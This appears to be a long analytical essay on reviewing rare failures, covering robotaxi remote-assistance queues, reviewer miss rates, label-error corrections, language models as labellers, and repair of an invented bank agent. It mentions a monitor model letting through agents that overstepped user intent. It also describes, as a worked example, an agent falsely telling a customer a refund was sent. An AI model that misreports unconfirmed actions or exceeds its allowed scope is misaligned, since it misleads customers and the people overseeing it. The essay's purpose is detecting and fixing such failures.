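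The city's case is stronger on the hotline, because the hotline had failed before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. California has since adopted rules that require a two-way link with first responders and a response within 30 seconds. They also require companies to direct their cars out of a declared emergency area within two minutes, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. From July 2028, another state law will require companies to notify local governments of systemwide failures, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

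### How a rule that is safe for one car fails for hundreds

A small model shows how the backlog can arise. The numbers are all assumptions, because Waymo doesn't publish its request rates or its staffing by city. Suppose a car driving through the dark area sends a confirmation request every 10 minutes on average. An assistant needs 30 seconds to look and answer, and 20 assistants are available for this city. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute.

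If a single neighbourhood loses power with 30 cars in it, the cars send about three requests a minute. Each car waits half a minute and then crosses. That is a short delay for a second opinion, and anyone who examined these crossings would approve of the rule.

Now suppose that the outage covers 600 cars. If they were all driving, they would send 60 requests a minute, which is 20 more than the assistants can answer. Simple subtraction suggests that the queue grows by 20 cars a minute and reaches 1,200 after an hour, twice as many cars as there are. The mistake is to forget that a waiting car makes no new requests. With N cars in the area and W of them standing, only N − W are driving, and they send (N − W)/10 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when this equals 40, so

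W = N − 400.

With 600 cars, 200 are standing at any moment. Each request then takes 5 minutes from question to answer, including the wait.

| Cars in the dark area | Requests answered per minute | Cars standing | Time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 30 seconds |
| 200 | 19 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 600 | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 800 | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |

Requests sometimes bunch together by chance, which adds some waiting when the assistants are almost fully occupied. The table ignores this, but the pattern stays the same. Up to about 420 cars, the rule causes almost no delay. Beyond that, each additional car in the area means one more car standing in the road.

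Cars send no new requests while they wait, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how bad the situation is. The assistants answer 40 requests a minute with either 600 or 800 cars, although twice as many cars are stuck when there are 800. An alert based on a sudden rise in requests, such as Waymo's, can work while the queue is forming. After that, staff need to watch the number of waiting cars and how long the oldest request has gone unanswered.

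The queue also forms quickly. In the model with 600 cars, more than 120 are stopped after 10 minutes and more than 170 after 20. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

Blocked junctions can lengthen the queue by making scenes harder for the assistants to read. If an answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, they can handle only 20 requests a minute. Then 400 of the 600 cars are standing, and each waits 20 minutes, four times as long as before.

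Doubling the staff to 40 would cut the number of standing cars from 200 to about 29, while halving how often cars request confirmation would cut it to about 15. Waymo's blackout marking reduces these requests. But it removes the confirmation safeguard in the very conditions for which Waymo introduced it, so the company needs evidence that cars cross dark signals safely without confirmation. Reviewers could gather some of this evidence from the 7,000 crossings by checking those where a car never requested confirmation and those where an assistant said no.

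Other companies describe different ways to limit the queue in their replies to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies about remote assistance. Aurora (2026) says its driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. The robotaxi company Zoox says it watches how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars when necessary. Neither letter reports how the arrangement performed in a citywide emergency.

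Cars can also hold each other up in ways the model doesn't include. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one car before the next could move. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests made the delays worse. A first-come, first-served queue would be a bad choice because a car blocking an ambulance may have been the last to request help.

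### Sampling the whole episode

Suppose a reviewer draws single crossings at random from the log of 20 December. In most of them, a car stops at a dark signal, perhaps asks for help, and then crosses safely. Even a crossing with a long wait may look correct, because the car followed its rule and hit nothing. The reviewer will notice the ambulance only if they draw the right car and look at the street behind it.

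Many cars, one rule and a limited staff combined to cause the failure, so the sampling unit has to be the whole episode. The record should run from the first dark signal to the last cleared street and include the number of cars in the area, the assistants on duty and the requests each assistant was qualified to answer. It should also include the time of every question and answer, the hotline calls and when somebody decided to suspend the service. Single crossings are still the right unit for judging whether the cars handle a dark junction safely.

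Counted by episode, the 1,593 stops are only one observation of how the service copes with a large blackout. For the same reason, clustered failures make a test less informative than its size suggests. The smaller outages in which the confirmation rule worked are separate episodes, but they all lie on the flat part of the table, so even many more of them would not reveal the rule's limit.

Large episodes are too rare to give a useful failure rate, so engineers have to create more of them. They can take the record of a small outage and rerun it with five times as many cars, fewer assistants or a failed mobile network. They should also group episodes by the strain on the service, as well as by cause. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio on 4 July 2026,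 and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. Better handling of dark signals would not have helped there, but a sample of "many cars stuck at once" would include both that night and the night the signals went dark.

### What automation leaves to people

Even with enough staff, each person still has to make the right decision. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases. But skills fade without use, and the operator no longer does the easy work that kept those skills fresh. Someone who takes over from a machine may therefore be out of practice when the job needs more skill than usual.

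Knowledge of the current situation also fades. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. People also can't watch closely all day. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

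Bainbridge saw a further difficulty in asking a person to check a computer's decisions. Companies use a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do it faster, so the person can't check each decision in the time available and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Remote assistance avoids part of this. Waymo's assistants don't watch a car continuously, so they need not stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. They answer a question, return to a pool and then take a question from another car, which may be in another city. But this means they haven't seen what led up to each scene. The skill problem also remains, because most questions are routine and the dangerous one looks much like the others.

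In the Austin school bus case, the remote assistant gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. All seven companies had told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would disregard unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, rightly argues that the case casts doubt on this. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors contradict the advice. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer when it requested help because its software was uncertain. All seven companies also refused to say how often assistants step in, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the assistants are wrong.

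### How long does it take to grasp a situation?

Most measurements come from drivers in partly automated cars who have to take over on request. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies. The average time from the request to the driver's first action was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People react faster when a crash is close, which explains part of the spread.

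People take longer to resume control when the situation isn't urgent, and their times vary more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. A system that allows only the average time would give slower drivers too little, so Eriksson and Stanton recommend designing for the whole range.

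A fast reaction also doesn't mean the driver has understood the scene. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking harder.

The experiment closest to a remote assistant's task is in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). Thirty-four people watched animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. Placement improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The scenes showed an ordinary three-lane road, so an unfamiliar junction at night with a police officer directing traffic would probably take longer to understand.

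Waymo says that its assistants usually answer within seconds, and it measures them on correctness and handling time. A speed target is reasonable for routine questions, but it pushes people to answer rare ones before they have seen enough. A company could check for this by comparing handling times for right and wrong answers in a sample of difficult cases.

### Approving what a software agent does

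People who use coding agents face a similar task, usually without training. The agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user approves or refuses. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show that people are careless, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose that one request in 10,000 would do serious damage. Two users might each approve 93% of requests, one by reading every request carefully and the other by refusing 7% at random without reading. The careful user would stop the dangerous request, while the other would approve it 93% of the time. To tell them apart, reviewers have to label a targeted sample of requests and work out how many of the harmful ones users refused.

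As people gain experience with an AI agent, they approve fewer of its actions individually. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening. That may be a better use of attention, but it relies on people noticing rare mistakes, and Mackworth's observers got worse at this kind of task as they kept watching.

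Auto mode reduces the burden on users by letting a second model approve most actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. It is also unknown how many of the same 52 cases users would have let through themselves, which is the comparison that matters.

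### Drills, staffing and time limits

Sampled rare events can give operators practice that normal work does not. Suppose an assistant answers 40,000 requests a year, and one request in 100,000 involves a school bus with its signals on and a confusing view. The assistant would see such a case about once every two and a half years. Adding one recorded case a week to the ordinary queue, without sending the assistant's answer to a real car, would provide about 50 a year.

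Such drills also measure performance. If 100 assistants each do 50 drills a year and get 2% wrong, the company has 100 errors to study and an estimated error rate with a margin of about 10% of that rate. The estimate will probably be too low, because frequent drills make the event less rare, and people searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears.

Waymo already trains its assistants on playback of recorded events and retrains them every six months, according to its letter to the senator. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and needs more training before returning to work. This rule protects passengers, but it may discourage assistants from reporting their own near misses, which are valuable cases for the sample.

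The difficulty on 20 December was the number of requests, and training on single requests would not have prepared anyone for that. An exercise for it needs to replay the recorded requests at their real pace, add the hotline calls, and include the managers who can suspend the service. It should measure how long callers wait and how long it takes someone to decide whether to suspend the service. The joint tabletop exercises San Francisco requested, in which officials and company staff talk through an emergency, would test the contacts and the plans but not whether anyone answers the phones.

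The same records help with staffing. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the queue model, backup staff who need half an hour to log in arrive after most of the queue has formed. Keeping twice the normal staff on duty all year for one bad evening would be expensive. A company would do better to send no more cars into an area than the staff on duty could handle if every car there started sending them questions.

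Time limits have to give assistants long enough to judge a case without leaving the car waiting where it obstructs traffic. If sampled cases show that assistants need 20 seconds to judge a difficult junction correctly, a 10-second limit will make them guess. If a waiting car would block a lane after a minute, it needs a safe action it can take by then without an answer, such as pulling over before it enters the junction. Agents also need a default for when no answer comes, and for a command that deletes files, the default should be to do nothing.

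The best evidence that drills help comes from other fields. In *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training*, Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008) studied births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born, which happens in about 2% of births. At a hospital in Bristol, 30 of 324 such babies (9.3%) were injured before staff began yearly practice on a model, and 6 of 262 (2.3%) were injured afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other improvements in care may have contributed, but the fall is large and the figures count actual injuries.

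Studies of pilots show the limits of predictable practice. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator with emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were slower and varied widely when the same emergency came unexpectedly. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) had ten pilots practise varied problems in an unpredictable order and ten practise a predictable set. The pilots whose practice was unpredictable did better in a later surprise test.

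Twenty pilots are a small sample, and comparable trials with remote assistants are hard to find. Still, the results support running drills without warning and varying the details of recorded cases. Showing assistants ten different buses, some with their signals off, makes them look at the lights, whereas replaying the Austin recording ten times may teach them to recognise that street and that bus instead.

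## How accurately do reviewers label rare failures?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, a simplified version of luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the lowest rate, each volunteer looked through 2,000 images that contained about 20 tools.

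In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people and disputed what it meant. They suspected that people often saw the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit, so they gave half the group a key for correcting the previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% to 31% as tools became rarer. With it, they rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically significant increase. But each group had only ten people, and the miss rate with the key still more than doubled. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in professionals too, and reported that in harder searches it persists even when people can correct their answers.

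The most realistic evidence comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. With these added, about 1% of the mammograms in the queue showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six in the laboratory.

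With only 50 cancers, the true miss rate in the clinic could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The set also included cancers that an earlier reader had overlooked, so 30% is not the miss rate for cancers in general. Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that a positive answer in the laboratory sent no patient for further tests, which may have made the radiologists more willing to give one. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

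Misses seem to become even more common as targets get rarer. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analyses millions of trials from the game, finds a logarithmic relationship between accuracy and frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers accuracy by about the same amount. Players have little at stake, but the result shows why the overall share of failures in a queue is not enough to predict reviewers' performance, since a queue may contain plenty of failures while one particular kind almost never appears.

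Unlike some other studies, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, though the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

### A stricter threshold for saying yes

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each case is. For acceptable cases, these impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for failures the mean is 3. The reviewer reports a failure whenever the impression exceeds a threshold.

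Raising the reviewer's threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 increases the share of failures missed from 6.7% to 31% and reduces the share of acceptable cases wrongly reported as failures from 6.7% to 0.6%. The reviewer can tell failures from acceptable cases equally well at both thresholds, but is less willing to report a failure at the higher one.

The stricter threshold makes sense if both mistakes are equally bad. Among 10,000 cases with 100 failures, the lower threshold produces about 7 misses and 661 false reports, and the higher one about 31 misses and 61 false reports. If d is the distance between the two means and p the prevalence, the threshold with the fewest mistakes is

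d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d.

For d = 3, this gives a threshold of 1.5 when half the cases are failures and about 3.0 when 1% are. At the higher threshold, the reviewer misses half of the failures. In safety work, a missed failure usually does far more harm than a false report, so raising the threshold when failures are rare is a bad habit.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, while their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals and novices showed similar shifts. The average is probably too large, because smaller studies reported bigger effects, a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the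 experiments used target rates between 2% and 5%, well above the rates of many AI failures.

People may also stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing, or their attention may drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) examined how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare and common targets, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The remedy depends on the cause, since a rest break may reduce mind wandering but won't change what someone expects to find.

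### From images to transcripts

Few comparable experiments have studied people reading logs or chat transcripts, so any conclusion about them depends on what causes reviewers' errors. Pressing the wrong key out of habit should matter little, because a reviewer spends minutes on a transcript and can usually change the label. Stopping early probably matters more, because a reviewer who has read 40 harmless turns of a conversation may skim the last ten, and an agent's log can contain one bad command among hundreds.

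Reviewers' threshold for labelling something a failure could rise or fall, depending on whether they learn if they were right. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people the correct answer after every image made the shift towards answering "no" much larger. Reviewers of AI failures rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate how many failures they miss.

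Without feedback, reviewers can start to apply a label more broadly as the cases it describes become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items along a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items they had previously left out. Later experiments in which people searched for targets mostly found no such widening, but labelling a chat reply as "manipulative" or "hateful" resembles sorting more than searching. If a developer halves the number of manipulative replies and the reviewers unconsciously widen the definition, the reported rate may hardly fall. A team can check for this by having reviewers relabel the same old cases every few months, without telling them which cases these are.

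### What a few wrong labels do to a rate

The sampling weights described earlier correct for how a team chose its cases, but they can't correct wrong labels. Let p be the true prevalence, r the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of failures they report) and f their false positive rate (the share of acceptable cases they wrongly report). The measured prevalence is then

m = r·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose that 0.1% of cases are failures, and that reviewers report 90% of failures and wrongly report 0.1% of acceptable cases. Among a million cases, they correctly report 900 of the 1,000 failures and wrongly report 999 of the 999,000 acceptable cases. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, and more than half of the reported failures are false. This happens even though reviewers are right about 99.9% of acceptable cases, because there are 999 times as many acceptable cases as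 failures.

Dobi and colleagues show that when failures are rare, false positives distort the measured failure rate far more than misses do. Reviewers who missed half of all failures would at worst halve the measured rate. False positives add an error of about f/p relative to the true rate, where f is the share of non-failures wrongly labeled as failures and p is the true failure rate. For a given f, this error grows without limit as failures become rarer. If f is about 0.1% and p is 0.01%, the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

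Targeted sampling can let a single false positive greatly distort the estimate. In the earlier example with 100 failures among a million events, reviewers read 1,000 flagged events, which count 10 times each, and 1,000 unflagged ones, which count 990 times each. With f = 0.1%, they will wrongly report about one event in each group. These two mistakes add about 1,000 to an estimate that should be 100, and nearly all of that comes from the unflagged event. Any failure reported in the unflagged group therefore deserves a second review before it enters the estimate.

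### Correcting the rate

If a team knows r and f, it can work backwards from the measured rate. Rewriting the formula as m = f + (r − f)·p and solving for p gives

p = (m − f)/(r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0019 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%, the true rate.

A small error in f has a large effect on the corrected rate because the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers. The table shows the corrected rate for different values of f when m is 0.19% and r is 90%.

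| False positive rate used | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.15% | 0.04% |
| 0.20% | −0.01% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, but the formula will produce one whenever the estimate of f exceeds the measured rate. If the estimates of m, r and f come from separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(m) + p²·Var(r) + (1 − p)²·Var(f)] / (r − f)².

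When failures are rare, p² is tiny, so uncertainty about r barely affects the estimate, while uncertainty about f affects it almost in full. Testing the reviewers on 100 known failures would measure r precisely enough to add only about 0.003 percentage points to the standard error here. Testing them on 10,000 cases known to be acceptable would produce about ten false positives and leave a standard error of 0.035 points, a third of the failure rate. Reducing that to 0.01 points would take more than 120,000 acceptable cases.

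The test cases must also resemble the real work. Suppose a team measures r on a set in which half the cases are failures and gets 88%, as in the mammogram laboratory, but reviewers catch only 70% in the ordinary queue. Even with no false positives, the corrected rate will be about a fifth too low. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw Pinterest's validation cases from the same daily sample as the measurement and apply the same weights. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels could be mistaken for a real trend.

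Removing the false positives often takes less work than estimating how many there are. In the example, a plain sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 19 reported failures, of which about ten would be false. An expert can recheck all 19 in an afternoon and reject most of the false ones. The team then only has to divide the remaining count by r to account for misses. This works as long as the expert judges independently and doesn't assume that a reported failure is real.

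### Planting, enriching and double review

Airports use Threat Image Projection mainly to train and monitor screeners, who rarely see real threats. The system inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe this system and test whether planting these images also helps people find real targets.

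Volunteers searched for letters among similar-looking ones. In one experiment with 32 people, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked at more of the targets, and their threshold for accepting one did not seem to change. But in another experiment, where people searched for both T and O and all the planted targets were of one letter, they did not get better at finding the other. Planting only school bus failures may therefore not help reviewers notice missed cyclists.

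Planting known failures gives a direct estimate of r, so it is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve detection. Evans and colleagues suggest routine planting to audit screening, and no radiologist in their study reported recognising an inserted mammogram. For AI logs, the planted cases should be real failures from old records, with dates and version numbers changed, because invented ones may be easy to recognise. The team has to leave the planted cases out when it calculates the failure rate. It should also plant acceptable cases that are hard to judge, because otherwise reviewers could score perfectly by reporting everything odd.

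Targeted sampling enriches the review queue, meaning that it raises the share of real failures in it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues got the improvement without the extra false alarms, so it is uncertain how much enrichment raises them. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a baggage experiment in which targets appeared in 98% of trials and people reported too many. Extra false alarms are tolerable when reviewers are looking for failures to repair, but they can badly distort an estimate of a rare failure's rate.

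A team that reviews flagged and unflagged cases should mix them and hide the risk scores from reviewers. Otherwise reviewers will expect no failures in the unflagged batch and may read it less carefully, even though the few failures in it have the largest weights.

Double review can reduce either missed failures or false reports, depending on how the team combines the answers. For the table, we assume that each reviewer misses 30% of failures, wrongly reports 0.1% of acceptable cases and makes mistakes independently of the others.

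| Rule for reporting a failure | Failures missed | False reports per million acceptable cases |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says yes | 30% | 1,000 |
| Either of two says yes | 9% | 2,000 |
| Both of two say yes | 51% | 1 |
| At least two of three say yes | 22% | 3 |

A sensible procedure is to send a case to an expert for the final decision if either reviewer labels it a failure. This keeps the number of missed failures low and the expert's caseload manageable.

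Real reviewers' mistakes are less independent than the table assumes, because the same cases are hard for everyone. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading, where a second person also reviews each case, reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But planting one test case for every 20 real ones adds only 5% to the work, while a second reviewer doubles it.

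### Language models as first labellers

Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model to label Pinterest's daily samples made labelling about 15 times faster from start to finish and cut operating costs by a factor of more than ten. The system can process over a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers did.

Before Pinterest uses the model's labels for a new policy, it compares the prevalence estimated from them with the prevalence estimated from a majority vote of three human reviewers. It also tests the model on a gold set, which contains cases labelled by policy experts. After launch, people check a random part of the daily sample, and Pinterest repeats the gold-set tests to catch changes in the model or the content.

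The table compares several labellers with a single trained but non-expert human reviewer in one policy area, with the experts' labels taken as correct. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Labeller | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
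| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three language-model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 |

A majority vote of three models produced fewer false positives than a single human reviewer but missed more violations. Pinterest tunes its prompts to favor this trade-off because false positives distort a prevalence estimate most when violations are rare. Switching from Gemini to Claude would lower sensitivity by 18 points, so the reported prevalence would drop even if nothing on the site had changed. Pinterest therefore fixes the model version where it can.

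Pinterest doesn't publish the absolute error rates, but the table sets a minimum for the single human reviewer's false positive rate. That rate can't be below zero, so a drop of 2.7 points means the reviewer wrongly labeled at least 2.7% of the acceptable items in the gold set as violations. At that rate on ordinary content, false positives would far outnumber real violations with a prevalence of 0.1%. The true rate on ordinary content is probably much lower, because gold sets tend to contain more borderline items, but a company still can't assume that human labels are accurate enough.

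Label errors tend to inflate the measured rate of a rare event, so Pinterest treats sudden rises with suspicion. It relabels the same items and sends the positives that most influence the estimate to experts. This is reasonable, but investigating only rises would correct errors that push the estimate up and miss those that push it down. The random daily checks help to prevent this.

Language models can also assist human reviewers instead of replacing them. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes trials at Google in which a model highlighted passages that might break a policy. The reviewers' precision and sensitivity both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. In a separate trial, a model decided 41.5% of a review queue by itself, mostly clearly harmless items. This process caught 95.1% of violations, and the other 4.9% would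 never reach a human reviewer.

Thomas and colleagues warn that reviewers may come to agree with the model. Suppose a model misses 10% of failures and a reviewer working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent and either can report a failure, together they miss only 2%. If the reviewer always accepts the model's label, together they miss 10%, even though their labels agree perfectly. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy when the reviewer has seen the model's label first.

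One remedy is to have reviewers label each case before they see the model's label. This takes longer, so a team could do it for a random share of cases and use only those to estimate the model's r and f. The team could also attach wrong suggestions to some planted cases and count how often reviewers accept them. In another of Google's designs, a person and the model label each case separately and more people review the disagreements, but this won't catch cases where both make the same mistake.

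### When the rule itself is unclear

Some cases, unlike those above, have no correct label because the written requirement doesn't settle them. Suppose a chat model tells a lonely user that it will always be there to talk. One reviewer calls this ordinary kindness and another calls it encouraging emotional reliance, though both have read and understood the whole conversation. A third reviewer's vote would produce a majority but wouldn't show that either of the first two had made a mistake.

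A team can find out whether reviewers disagree because one missed something or because the rule is unclear by asking them to name the rule they applied and the words that broke it. If one reviewer overlooked a sentence, pointing it out will usually end the dispute. If they still disagree, an expert with authority over the policy has to decide what the rule means. Pinterest's experts make similar distinctions when they review widely seen positives that keep recurring. Unclear rules lead to policy changes, new threats go to the enforcement teams, and labelling mistakes become test cases for the model.

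Dobi and colleagues report that most of the model's false positives are items close to the policy line. Pinterest counts them as errors because the metric has to match the written policy, though users may well dislike seeing these items. In many policy areas, unclear cases and changes in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, so labelling more items would not make the daily figures much steadier.

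Until an expert settles the rule, the team should report the failure rate as a range. If reviewers of 10,000 random replies agree on 12 failures and remain divided over nine more, the rate is 0.12% if the disputed replies don't count as failures and 0.21% if they do, before allowing for sampling error. A later decision to count them would raise the reported rate from the lower figure by three-quarters with no change in the model. The team therefore has to relabel its older samples under the new rule before comparing versions of the system.

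## How do reviewed cases change the evaluation of a system?

Once reviewers have agreed on a label, engineers can use the case to repair the system and to test later versions. In an invented example, a bank's customer-service agent, built on a language model, handles a million conversations a month and can refund fees. Each month, a filter flags the 5,000 or so conversations in which a tool returns an error or doesn't respond, and reviewers read 500 of them. In one, a customer asks for an £80 refund, the refund tool doesn't respond, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

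### From one case to a release decision

The bank's written rules forbid the agent to report an action as done until a tool has confirmed it. Two reviewers agree that the agent broke this rule, and they find four more cases among the 500. Each flagged conversation had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so five failures suggest about 50 a month.

The reviewers then grade severity. This customer will wait for money that never comes and will probably complain, so the harm is small and the bank can undo it. The same failure would have been much worse if the customer had asked the agent to block a stolen card. The reviewers therefore record two grades, one for what happened and one for the worst plausible result of the same behaviour.

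To find the cause, an engineer reruns the conversation 100 times with a tool that returns nothing, and the agent makes the false promise 64 times. When the tool returns a clear error message, the agent makes it only twice. The agent apparently treats the lack of a response as success, which nobody could have established from the transcript alone. The engineer files the case under "unconfirmed action reported as done". A narrower category, such as "refund error", might lead the team to fix refunds but not card blocking.

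The engineer next creates close variants of the case by combining four actions, three tool faults and ten ways of asking, which gives 120 test conversations. The engineer adds 30 in which the tool does confirm the action, because an agent that never confirmed anything would pass the other 120. A colleague hides 40 of the 120 from the people doing the repair, to check later whether the repair works on conversations they haven't seen. Every test runs 20 times on both the old and the new version because the agent's answers vary.

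The repaired agent looks up the account before it confirms anything, and it passes. The bank gives it to a random half of its customers for a month and leaves the rest with the old version. Reviewers read 500 flagged conversations from each half without knowing which version they are reading, and find five failures with the old version and none with the new. If the two versions failed equally often, all five failures would come from the old version about once in 32 tries. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, so the bank asks reviewers to read the other 4,000 flagged conversations before it decides. It also samples conversations at random from both halves, because the repair may have caused failures that the filter doesn't flag.

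### Why three collections must stay apart

The bank needs separate sets of cases for fixing the agent, for checking that old failures stay fixed, and for measuring the failure rate. Engineers study the first set closely and may train the model on it, so good results on those cases are weak evidence that the agent will do well on others.

The regression set contains cases that some earlier version failed and that every later version must pass. It is useful because old failures often return when somebody changes another part of the system. But engineers can't use it to estimate a failure rate, because it includes only cases that some version failed. It can even make an unrepaired system look repaired, because a case that rarely triggers the failure will usually pass a single rerun. Engineers therefore also need to run the old version on the set many times.

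The failure rate has to come from a fresh sample, random or weighted, that nobody used during the repair. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) describe the same division in software engineering between debug testing and acceptance testing.

Once a team has used a fresh sample to estimate the failure rate, it can send the failures to the repair team, but the next version then needs a new sample. A new sample is also needed if the team used the first one to choose between versions. If ten versions are equally good and each would show ten failures on average, the lowest of the ten counts will typically be five or six, so the chosen version will look almost twice as good as it is. The labelling rules also have to stay the same between versions, as OpenAI's graders did between its forecasts and its checks after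 release.

Teams that mix these collections can reach badly wrong conclusions. Suppose the bank's agent has 1,000 failures of all kinds in a million conversations. Over five months, filters have caught 200 failures of 40 rare types, and each type occurs about once a month. The old agent fails all 200 cases on every run.

| Change to the agent | Known failures passed | Failures per million conversations |
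|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 200 | 1,000 |
| A repair that works only for the recorded wordings | 200 of 200 | about 1,000 |
| A repair of all 40 rare types | 200 of 200 | 960 |
| The same repair, with a new fault that affects 1 conversation in 10,000 | 200 of 200 | 1,060 |
| A repair of five common types that no filter flags | 0 of 200 | 600 |

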